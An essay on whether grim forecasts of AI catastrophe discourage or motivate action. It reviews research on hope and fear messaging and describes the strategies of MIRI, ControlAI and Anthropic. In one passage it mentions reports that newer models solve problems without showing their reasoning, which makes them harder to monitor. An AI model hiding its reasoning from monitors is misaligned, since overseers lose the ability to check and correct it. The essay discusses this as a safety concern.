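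Global carbon emissions did not grow in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether hearing about such progress would encourage people to do more. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about efforts to cut emissions. Readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated than readers of the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make them feel more capable of helping. In a separate survey of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly related to motivation, and hopeful ones much less so.

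The optimistic message described what other people had already achieved, so readers could reasonably conclude that less was left for them to do. A minister could draw the same conclusion from a low p(doom). Hornsey and Fielding did not test optimistic messages that depend on people acting, such as telling them that a treaty is achievable if enough of them campaign for it.

### Two kinds of doubt

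People can doubt that others will act, or doubt that acting would help. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research that separated these doubts, along with two kinds of hope. The researchers surveyed 1,310 American adults who accepted, at least to some extent, that the climate was warming. They asked how likely each person was to do things like sign a petition or contact an official, and compared the answers with four attitudes:

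| Attitude | Typical belief | Correlation with intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.19 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | −0.43 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't fight Mother Nature | −0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the attitude and the intention rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Samin's pessimism is closest to constructive doubt, since he thinks governments could prevent a catastrophe but probably won't. People with more of this doubt were slightly more willing to act. The link between constructive hope and willingness to act was also stronger among people with more constructive doubt. It seems possible, and perhaps useful, to believe that people can solve a problem but are failing to.

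The −0.43 for fatalistic doubt applies mostly to people who think the outcome was never in human hands, and less to those who are nearly certain of doom but think humanity had a chance and wasted it. The researchers measured fatalistic doubt with a mixture of statements. An extreme pessimist about AI might well agree with one of them, that it is already too late to do anything. Another, that humans can't affect the climate at all, appeals to people who see warming as a natural process. People who scored high on fatalistic doubt also tended to score high on false hope, with a correlation of 0.64, and hardly anyone with a p(doom) of 99% expects nature to solve the problem of superintelligence.

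The survey also can't show what causes what. People who dislike petitions may find it comforting to believe that petitions are useless.

### Attempts to make people more hopeful

To find out whether hope causes action, researchers have to change how hopeful people are and then see what they do. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which ranges from supporting a policy to joining a protest. "Hopium" is slang for hope that works like a sedative. In 24 of the studies, researchers tried to make people more hopeful, in 33 different ways.

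On average, the attempts increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations (Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals). This effect is tiny. If we randomly picked one person who had received a hopeful message and one who had not, the first would be more engaged about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. But the results varied a good deal between studies, and a similar attempt in a new setting could plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.31 to 0.48.

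The most common approach was to persuade people that society could solve the problem. Across twelve attempts, its average effect was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Two attempts to show people how they personally could contribute did somewhat better, at 0.18, though this could also be chance. The pattern was similar in the surveys. Hope about climate change in general correlated only weakly with engagement (0.13), while hope about actions people could take themselves correlated more strongly (0.40).

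By far the largest effect, 0.49, came from two long programmes: a training course for environmental educators and a simulation of climate negotiations. The educators resemble existential-risk workers more than most participants in these studies do, because they already cared about the problem and dealt with it in their jobs. *Untangling the components of hope* (2019) examines why a programme got people to discuss climate change more, which they already wanted to do. The programme worked by helping them find more ways to start such discussions and get around obstacles, not by making them feel more determined. For someone who has lost heart about AI policy, the equivalent might be a list of six officials she hasn't yet contacted, with advice on how to approach each.

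This is encouraging, but neither of the two long programmes had a control group. The researchers compared participants before and after each programme, so some of the improvement may have come from other events or from participants reporting what the organisers hoped to hear.

It is also unclear whether any of these attempts worked by raising hope. The attempts that raised hope most also raised engagement most, but this pattern disappeared when Geiger and colleagues removed a single study with an unusually large effect. They also describe earlier research in which the link between hope and engagement vanished or reversed once the researchers accounted for people's belief that action could make a difference. In the American survey that Undark describes, hope still predicted willingness to act after a similar adjustment, but its researchers measured that belief with only one question.

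If people act mainly because they believe action can make a difference, pessimists have less reason to worry that their forecasts will discourage action. People would be responding more to the marginal effect of acting, or their impression of it, than to the overall odds.

In three of the attempts, people read that conditions could stay as they were if society acted on climate change. This seems to have lowered engagement by 0.19, although the result was not quite statistically significant. The comparison groups had read about the severe damage that would follow if society did nothing, so the warnings may have motivated people more without the reassuring messages discouraging anybody.

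### Fear and something to do about it

Researchers have studied frightening messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving since the 1950s. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in all. In each, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a milder message or none. The frightened groups moved further towards what the message recommended, with a modest average effect of 0.29 across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. That is more than three times the average effect of trying to raise hope about the climate, but the subjects and kinds of experiment differed, so the comparison doesn't show that fear works better than hope.

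An old theory holds that moderate fear motivates people and extreme fear makes them turn away. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high fear did no better than moderate fear (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that extra fear neither helps nor harms, but the range is wide enough that it could have done a fair amount of either undetected. If an audience is already convinced that AI might kill everyone, these results offer no reason to think that raising the stated probability from 50% to 95% would make them do more.

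Frightening messages worked better when they reassured people that they could do something about the danger, with an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 without that reassurance. The communication researcher Kim Witte had explained this kind of result by proposing that people who feel threatened and think they can't protect themselves try to control their fear instead of the danger, for example by changing the subject. The average effect without reassurance was still clearly above zero, which contradicts a strong version of the theory that predicts such messages will backfire.

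The reassurance can be that people are able to do what the message recommends, or that doing it will work. A campaigner who gives an AI treaty one chance in twenty can honestly offer the first kind, by explaining that phoning a senator's office takes five minutes and giving out the number. She can't honestly promise that the call will keep anyone safe, as a doctor almost can with a vaccine. She can only explain what she thinks a few hundred calls would change, such as whether the senator attends a hearing. This would pass Salamon's test for honest leadership, but it may not motivate people as much as a vaccine's promise of protection does.

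Fear also had a larger average effect on things people do once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than on things they must keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Signing a petition is a one-time action, while a career in biosecurity is closer to exercise, though it takes up most of the week for decades. This comparison and the one for reassurance are both between different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

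*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises researchers' long dispute over such appeals. Critics argue that frightening people triggers defensive reactions and rarely changes what they do. One reason the dispute continues is that researchers seldom observe behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most published since 2020. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one article reported whether people got vaccinated. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening material, and found no difference in how many had the injection.

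It may be a mistake to worry so much about emotional tone. *Chilling results* compared appeals to the good feelings of helping the environment with appeals to the bad feelings of not helping. A plain request to act did at least as well as either.

### People who act without expecting to win

Some people keep working for a cause they think will fail. At one climate march, interviewers asked dozens of participants what gave them hope that global warming could be reduced. One common answer was that nothing did, and that they were marching out of duty. These marchers are examples of what van der Lugt calls blue hope. Others said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many people felt the same way.

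The second answer suggests that acting can produce hope, not only result from it, which is another reason to be careful with correlations between the two. It may also be useful to organisers, because a discouraged volunteer might recover more by coming to a meeting than by reading a more optimistic forecast. But interviews at a march miss anyone whose pessimism kept them at home.

Some people seem to work better when they expect to do badly. In the 1980s the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a habit they called defensive pessimism. A student who has usually done well in exams still expects to fail the next one, imagines in detail how it could go wrong, and prepares for each possibility. In their experiments, students with this habit performed about as well as optimists. They performed worse when an experimenter told them they would probably do well, apparently because the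 reassurance interrupted their preparation.

Advice to be more hopeful could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to help, while benefiting others, such as the discouraged alignment researcher Ladish described. If a hopeful talk made half of an audience more active by 0.30 standard deviations and the other half less active by 0.14, the average effect would be 0.08, the figure Geiger and colleagues found. Their data don't show that this happened, but a small average can't rule it out. A team manager would do better to ask each colleague what helps than to choose one mood for everybody.

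Defensive pessimism helps less when the outcome is mostly outside a person's control. The student's exam result depends mainly on her own preparation, so if she fears a question on the French Revolution, she can revise it. Someone with a p(doom) of 80% fears an outcome that depends mostly on companies and governments, and imagining extinction in detail gives most people nothing to prepare. The habit is more useful for smaller parts of the work. A campaigner who expects tomorrow's meeting with a minister to go badly can list the six objections the minister is likely to raise and prepare an answer to each.

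### Headlines about extinction

Most experiments on fear concern dangers that people already accept, such as cancer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) instead tested messages about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, to see whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as many critics claim. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, five about its present harms, five about its benefits or, in the control group, none.

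The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been due to chance. With or without headlines, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

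This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries, at least for the next few minutes. It doesn't show whether such headlines make people give up. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the results in their article are about how people rated the risks. Someone whose rating of the danger rises by a quarter of a point might write to her senator or do nothing.

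Five headlines are also mild exposure compared with the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. Many people who now see a warning about AI have already heard several from AI researchers.

A survey of fatalism about AI would need to ask separately about at least how likely people think a catastrophe is and whether they think anything they or their government could do would change that. Combining the two would be misleading, since constructive and fatalistic doubt had opposite relationships with willingness to act in the climate survey. A pollster who asked only for p(doom) would group both kinds of doubters together.

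### From an afternoon to a career

Almost all of these studies measured what people felt, intended or did within a day of seeing a message. Researchers measured engagement immediately in 21 of the 24 experiments on hope and the climate, and measured outcomes on the same day in about four-fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed. Only one of the 46 studies of hope and the climate concerned committed activists. It surveyed members of the British protest group Extinction Rebellion and included no experiment. A person deciding whether to spend another ten years on AI policy differs from most of these participants in ways that might matter. She already knows the arguments, has friends in the field, and has probably recovered from several bouts of gloom.

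Short experiments can mislead about long work even when their results are correct. Suppose 100 people join a field every year and a tenth of its members leave. Its size will settle at

100 / 0.10 = 1,000 people.

Now suppose a grimmer message attracts 12% more recruits but raises the share who leave each year from 10% to 12%. The field will settle at

112 / 0.12 = 933 people.

An experimenter who measured only recruitment would recommend the message, although it would shrink the field. Members would also be less experienced, because they would stay for an average of a little over eight years instead of ten. These numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way. If van der Lugt is right that optimists burn out, a grim message might reduce departures as well as increase recruitment. The experiments on mood cannot settle this, because hardly any of the researchers followed people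 for more than a few weeks.

In a better test, the organisers of a training course for new AI safety researchers could give every student the same forecast in one of two honest forms, chosen at random. Half would hear that the risk is 80%, and the other half would hear the conditional forecasts behind that figure, such as 95% if governments do nothing and 20% if they agree to stop. Two years later, the organisers could check who was still working on the problem and what they had achieved.

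The difficulty is finding enough students. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.49, the organisers would need about 65 people in each group, which a large course might manage. For an effect of 0.08, they would need about 2,450 in each, which would be hard to recruit from a field this specialised.

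## What pessimistic organisations did

Experiments that last an afternoon can't show how a grim forecast affects people over a decade, but a few organisations have worked under one for years. Their records are weak evidence about cause and effect. The forecasts were not randomly assigned, public interest in AI rose sharply while the organisations were changing course, and most accounts of them come from their own staff or from competitors for donors. Failed organisations also leave fewer accounts. The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups in Washington that campaigned about these risks, did not get the funding it needed, and a study of pessimists whose campaigns grew would miss it.

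### MIRI's turn to politics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such AI safe. It spent several years building a community of people interested in the problem, turned to mathematical research in 2013, and started a set of engineering projects in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that these projects had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main effort.

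So MIRI's pessimism about technical work came partly from trying it. For the next two years its staff looked for better plans, continued some research on a smaller scale, and argued with other researchers about how bad the situation was. Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" in April 2022, during this search. Some readers took the post as a surrender, and the impression lasted. More than three years later, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of a book from MIRI, still began with that post.

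In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. It had become less hopeful that anybody would solve alignment in time, but more hopeful about politics because officials and the public had reacted more sensibly than it expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

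A change like this can happen with little or no change in p(doom). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation first gives research a 4% chance of preventing extinction and politics 1%, and later gives research 1% and politics 3%. If the chances add, its p(doom) rises only from 95% to 96%, but its best plan changes from research to politics. MIRI switched because of its forecasts for particular plans, just as Ewa, the invented pessimist, should work on a treaty because of hers.

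There is good evidence that the forecast changed MIRI's strategy, but only weak evidence that it changed how much work MIRI did. Yudkowsky eased off in 2022, and the organisation's research had already shrunk by then, but both followed the failure of its main project, which would have disrupted an optimistic organisation too. By 2024 MIRI was expanding its communications team. It doesn't publish a complete list of its projects and their costs, so outsiders can't compare its total effort before and after the change in strategy.

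In the announcement, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the change of strategy, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning and should aim its work at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politicians but would discourage people from technical research. In that case, the change could do harm even if MIRI's own research was hopeless, because other people's research might not be.

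MIRI's best-known piece of public campaigning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which calls for a global shutdown of the race to superintelligence. The Decoder quotes Yudkowsky calling anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". This bluntness has not put off everyone who disagrees with the forecast. The book's website, on a page called *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US military's Joint AI Center. He doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the proposals deserve serious consideration. Publishers choose which endorsements to use, so his doesn't show how many others in his position were put off by the title.

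In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (April 2026) explained why he wants a worldwide treaty and puts little value on smaller victories. A campaign that stops one coal-fired power station leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air, even if every other campaign fails. He argued that closing 5% of AI research, by contrast, would not save 5% of humanity, because the other researchers would carry on and everybody would die a little later. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in a city that had banned data centres. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore gather the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

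Yudkowsky is right that a treaty which almost passes saves nobody, but by Gowers's arithmetic it is still worth making one slightly more likely to pass. Delaying extinction also has some value, even to someone certain that it will come. If people alive today would live another 40 years on average without extinction, postponing it by a month gives them as many extra years of life in total as saving about 17 million of them. So a national law that only slowed AI down could be well worth passing, unless it made a treaty less likely.

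The essay also reports that Yudkowsky had told supporters of a national ban on new data centres that an AI could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a provision against exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians were sometimes much more sensible than he had once expected. MIRI had recorded a similar surprise in 2023. Politicians may have become more receptive as AI improved, but MIRI may also have neglected them for years because of a forecast it had hardly tested.

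Many of the essay's admirers still hold that forecast. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply published the same month, points out that LessWrong readers made Yudkowsky's post one of the most popular of the past year, although many of them consider electoral politics pointless or harmful. It asks how they expect anyone to pass such a law without a political movement to support it.

### A campaign that experts advised against

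ControlAI, a British non-profit organisation, had campaigned on several subjects, including faked videos, before it planned to talk to lawmakers about extinction and binding regulation. Many policy experts told its staff that politicians would not be receptive and that it should stick to current issues. It went ahead anyway, sending cold emails to lawmakers and briefing those who agreed to meet. The plan's originator concluded that persuasion was the easiest step, because most lawmakers had never heard of the problem and, once they had, did not want to die. He thought it was harder to get their attention and to find something useful for each of them to do.

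By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had signed its statement. About three in four is a high rate, though lawmakers who agree to meet ControlAI are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. Superintelligence also came up in two House of Lords debates that January. In one of them (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban.

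A critic on LessWrong recounted the signatures and found that only about 35 came from the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest came from the unelected House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or something on issues such as faked images and data centres' energy use. Another motion had attracted 33 MPs that month, so the critic thought enough MPs disliked AI in general to supply 35 signatures easily.

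Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. The experts had forecast that politicians would not listen, and ControlAI showed with some emails and meetings that many would. That doesn't show that they will vote for a costly law, or that the campaign achieves more than testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, which the campaign's originator had dismissed as a distraction. Another commenter similarly distinguished signatures on a vague statement from laws that would stop companies from making a great deal of money.

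The campaign has since moved on to legislation. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a bill, written with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to start work on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, but that bills introduced this way very rarely become law.

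Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but ministers were open to narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November.

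Sobel gives the newest total, over 125 parliamentarians, in an article supporting the bill. That is not many more than in February, so the list has grown more slowly since then. But the letter to Burnham asked its signatories to endorse a particular ban, which is a stronger commitment than signing a general statement. No ban has become law. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a more modest proposal, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, much like MIRI's off switch. It had the support of just over ten MPs.

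*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Yudkowsky and Soares had met Sanders seven months earlier. It is unclear how much the meeting influenced him, since he has distrusted powerful companies for decades and may have needed little persuasion.

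### The plan from 2024

Others in AI safety had put more hope in companies than in parliaments. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, sets out the plan they were following in 2024. It defines losing as passing a point after which catastrophe is likely and the AI safety community can do little about it.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI soon. Companies would therefore promise to stop if tests revealed certain dangers, which might give researchers more time. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but not yet too powerful, using safety methods good enough for systems that doubled or tripled the speed of research. They would then use those systems to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The author admits that people gave this last step the least thought and that many hoped to improvise. A commenter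 objected that this was the plan of one influential group in Berkeley, not of the whole field.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* concludes that the companies' promises, known as responsible scaling policies, are unlikely to hold. Its author had helped write the original proposal for them. Most companies adopted weaker versions than Anthropic, several never said they would withdraw a dangerous model, and Anthropic later relaxed its own policy. AI had also advanced so quickly that it might do nearly all programming by 2028. None of the ambitious attempts to understand or control AI from first principles had produced major results. The Trump administration was openly hostile to AI safety and had antagonised the allies whose help an international agreement would need.

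The author also worries that most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic, so any mistake the company makes about safety would become the field's mistake. A commenter called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many other organisations. Others thought it truer of technical research than of policy, because researchers outside the leading companies can't study dangerous behaviour that only the largest models show.

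Even so, *Have we already lost?* concludes that we have not. Its third part argues that hardly anyone with power wants to die, that the American public distrusts AI, and that most of the government institutes and company safety teams created by 2024 still exist. People take the dangers more seriously now that there are concrete examples of what sounded abstract in 2024. It also argues that European governments might be readier to oppose a reckless American project after their quarrels with Washington, that improvised safety methods have kept working on more capable models than some researchers expected, and that Anthropic can now compete with the best developers.

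Several of these hopes are fragile. One was that models' written reasoning remained fairly honest and useful for monitoring them, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Anthropic's success is listed as a reason for hope, but also as a reason for doom because so much talent has gone there. The definition of losing may also be too narrow. As one commenter observed, other people might still steer events after the AI safety community had lost its influence. For example, a parliament could still pass a law even if its members had never heard of responsible scaling policies.

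The plan did respond to a forecast, but it seems to treat "nobody can halt AI soon" as a fixed condition, whereas MIRI and ControlAI treated it as something they might change. Two years later neither had achieved a halt, so the forecast was correct for that period. Nobody can know whether it would have been correct if more of the field's money and staff had gone into politics in 2024.

### How closed is the field?

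In 2022 MIRI, one of the most pessimistic organisations, still spoke mostly to technical people. By 2025 its leaders were writing for the general public and touring to promote their book. This is evidence against the idea that grim forecasts make organisations withdraw from outsiders.

There is plenty of evidence of insularity elsewhere. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people) cites a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent experts what mistakes their field was making. Their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. One of the experts, Daniel Filan, remarked that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." In March 2026, a protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco, a city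 with a long tradition of protest. The protesters were mostly men and nearly all white.

Seventeen experts are a small sample, and a small protest could mean that few people care enough to come. But some organisations do hide what they think. The head of a European think tank described a joint submission by about ten groups to an international consultation. Most of the groups had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but they feared that officials would dismiss the document if it mentioned a risk the officials disputed, so it named none. The think tank debated for two weeks, declined to sign and sent its own submission. It had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which its head now considers a mistake.

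Such caution resembles a bunker mentality in assuming that outsiders can't cope with the truth, but its origin was different. According to Transformer, the field began with the belief that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anyone's help, and that publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. That belief combines optimism about the group with pessimism about everyone else. MIRI gave up its quiet approach when it lost confidence that the small group would succeed.

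Going public doesn't rule out distrust either. ControlAI is very open with members of parliament but rather less open with others in AI safety. Its originator says that a "Spectre" of fear, ambition and ties to AI companies leads people in the field to keep finding clever reasons not to speak plainly about extinction. He wrote that readers who wanted to object that a signature isn't a law should consider why that was their first thought. But the objection was fair, and a group that treats fair objections as symptoms of the Spectre will find it harder to learn from them.

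### Who believed the warnings

The field's early fear of publicity had some basis. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who warned about superintelligence helped create the companies they now fear. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the organisation that became MIRI. Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence inspired OpenAI's founders, two of whom had recently signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about the risks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about those risks, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 a group left OpenAI, citing safety, and started Anthropic.

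Anyone who warns about superintelligence is claiming both that people can build it and that it could kill them. An entrepreneur may believe only the first claim, or believe both and think he would build it more carefully than others. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he raised the danger of encouraging such entrepreneurs with two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, and that both agreed it was plausible but didn't explain why the benefits of publicity would outweigh it. He expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did, and thinks that once officials believe AI is immensely powerful, they will fund it for military purposes instead of stopping it.

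His history shows that the warnings contributed, but not how much difference they made. Computing power was getting cheaper anyway, and Google or someone else might have reached the same point a few years later. His prediction about governments is a serious objection to any campaign that explains the power of AI better than its danger. The objection is weaker against ControlAI's bill, which would ban a specific technology and give lawmakers nothing to fund.

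Landau-Taylor also attacks the goal of buying time. He thinks that American institutions are getting worse, so a government in 2035 would handle superintelligence less well than one in 2025, and that nobody has explained how delay would make people more careful. Commenters replied that most supporters of delay want time for technical research, which accumulates even when governments decline. That is a good answer for somebody who expects the research to succeed, but it doesn't help MIRI much, which doubts that researchers can solve the problem with present human abilities. Yudkowsky proposes waiting until people have found ways to make humans more intelligent. Landau-Taylor considers this plan hopelessly impractical, but admits that it makes sense if one grants all its premises.

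He also thought there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and recommended improving institutions in general instead. In the nearly two years since, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. That advice now looks riskier, because better universities and civil services take decades to build.

### Whether to recruit ordinary people

The article about "normies" draws the opposite lesson from the field's history. Experts tried for years to get AI regulated through private meetings, and it hasn't worked. Politicians respond to voters, and voters worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres near local schools. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, thinks campaigners should first approach people who have those worries. In his view, campaigners need to convince people "that they can make a difference" more than that superintelligence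 is bad. This fits the experiments on fear and hope, in which people responded better when they believed action was possible.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a mass movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a broad movement to drop extinction from its demands once bargaining starts. A 2025 poll gives him some support, since existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. But the poll supports the case for a broad movement equally well, because a cause that ranks last is unlikely to win without allies.

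Yudkowsky's argument for a treaty makes this harder to settle. If he is right, many of the victories such a coalition could win, like a state law against new data centres, would do almost nothing to prevent extinction unless they bought useful time or trained people who later campaigned for a treaty. A coalition could therefore keep winning for years, and keep its members' spirits up, without lowering the risk much. A campaigner who joins one to get a treaty should decide in advance what would count as progress, such as a certain number of legislators mentioning extinction without being asked.

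### Building because others will

Anthropic had fears like MIRI's but treated them as a reason to build AI. It has long argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to those who care less. This argument rests on pessimism about rivals and governments. Yudkowsky agrees that some of Anthropic's employees are better than the rest of the industry, but told the New York Times that this makes no difference and that the law should treat all the companies alike.

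Anthropic can be safer than its rivals and still increase the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 60% if a careless developer builds superintelligence first and 40% if a careful one does. If only careless developers compete, the risk is 60%. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of being first, the risk falls to

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

But its arrival also makes the others hurry. If that adds 12 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the total is 62%, and the careful company has made everyone slightly less safe. The company helps only if the added risk is below ten points. Nobody has measured how much its care reduces the risk or how much its arrival adds. Other developers' weaker policies suggest that Anthropic was more careful, at least on paper. But Landau-Taylor's history suggests that new companies with good intentions speed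 up the race.

For some years Anthropic's promise to stop under certain conditions was part of the answer to this worry. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic had some evidence for this, since rivals had not matched its original policy. But under the old commitment, outsiders had known in advance what would make the company stop. Now they have to trust a judgement that Anthropic will make under commercial pressure.

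In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the accusation that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all have the same objection.

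The company's defenders can point to what it did after February. Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in September, and he has called for more government oversight despite President Trump's resistance, as Cappelletti reports. These actions are consistent with believing that a pause works only if everyone joins it, but a company that preferred to keep building and expected no agreement might say the same things. As in the game of pausing and racing, a leader who announces that rivals will never stop gives them a reason to keep going.

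The protesters in San Francisco had suggested a way to tell these apart. They asked the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if everyone else did too. If a company is right that its rivals won't pause, it would give up nothing by promising this, because the condition would never be met. If it is wrong, the promise could help start a pause. The promise would have to specify which companies "everyone else" includes and who would check that they had stopped, since a developer that secretly continued could gain a great deal. The outside evaluators in Amodei's proposal could do some of this checking.

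## How individuals respond to grim forecasts

An organisation that loses faith in its plan can adopt another, as MIRI did, but the people who work there also have to decide whether to pay into a pension, whether to have children and how to get through an ordinary week. Most of what we know about their responses comes from people who chose to write about themselves online. These accounts show which responses are possible but not how common they are, and anyone who gave up quietly is unlikely to have published one.

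### Pensions, debts and children

During the Cold War, staff at the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, did not save for retirement because they thought a war would probably kill them first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the world came to nuclear war. He still tells his readers to save for retirement, even though he thinks superhuman AI will very likely destroy everything of value if people build it reasonably soon.

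He argues that normal life is worth living even for someone with a very high p(doom). A normal future might still happen, and a person who has not prepared for one will worry about it now. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, he writes, but not for years. Someone who has staked everything on the world ending will also find it hard to admit being wrong.

A rough calculation supports him about pensions. Suppose a woman of 35 saves $1,000, which grows by 5% a year after inflation to about $4,320 when she is 65. If she gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving until then, as Samin might, the expected sum is $864, slightly less than she put in. But she will probably need money more in old age, and saving is worthwhile if a dollar is at least 1.16 times as useful to her then as it is today. At a 1% chance of survival, it would have to be 23 times as useful. Most published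 estimates therefore leave the case for a pension largely unchanged, while Yampolskiy's 99.99% risk would eliminate it. Mowshowitz adds that an American who becomes sure the end is near can empty a retirement account in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax.

Critics sometimes ask why people who expect doom don't borrow as much as they can. Mowshowitz asks in reply what the borrower will do if the loan falls due in 2033 and the world is still there. Even someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone by 2050 may have to repay the money first. Borrowing makes sense only for a person who is confident about the date and has a good use for the cash, while warning people or working on the problem can be justified with much less confidence. He recalls an earlier period when people he knew overextended themselves because they expected the end soon. One acquaintance counted dozens of cases. Mowshowitz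 thinks most of these people had picked up the belief from one another, and he advises readers to consider whether the same thing is happening to them.

Mowshowitz says unequivocally that nearly everyone should have children despite grim forecasts. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and says children give their parents something to protect. He would not hide the risk from his own children, but sees no use in telling them they may not grow up.

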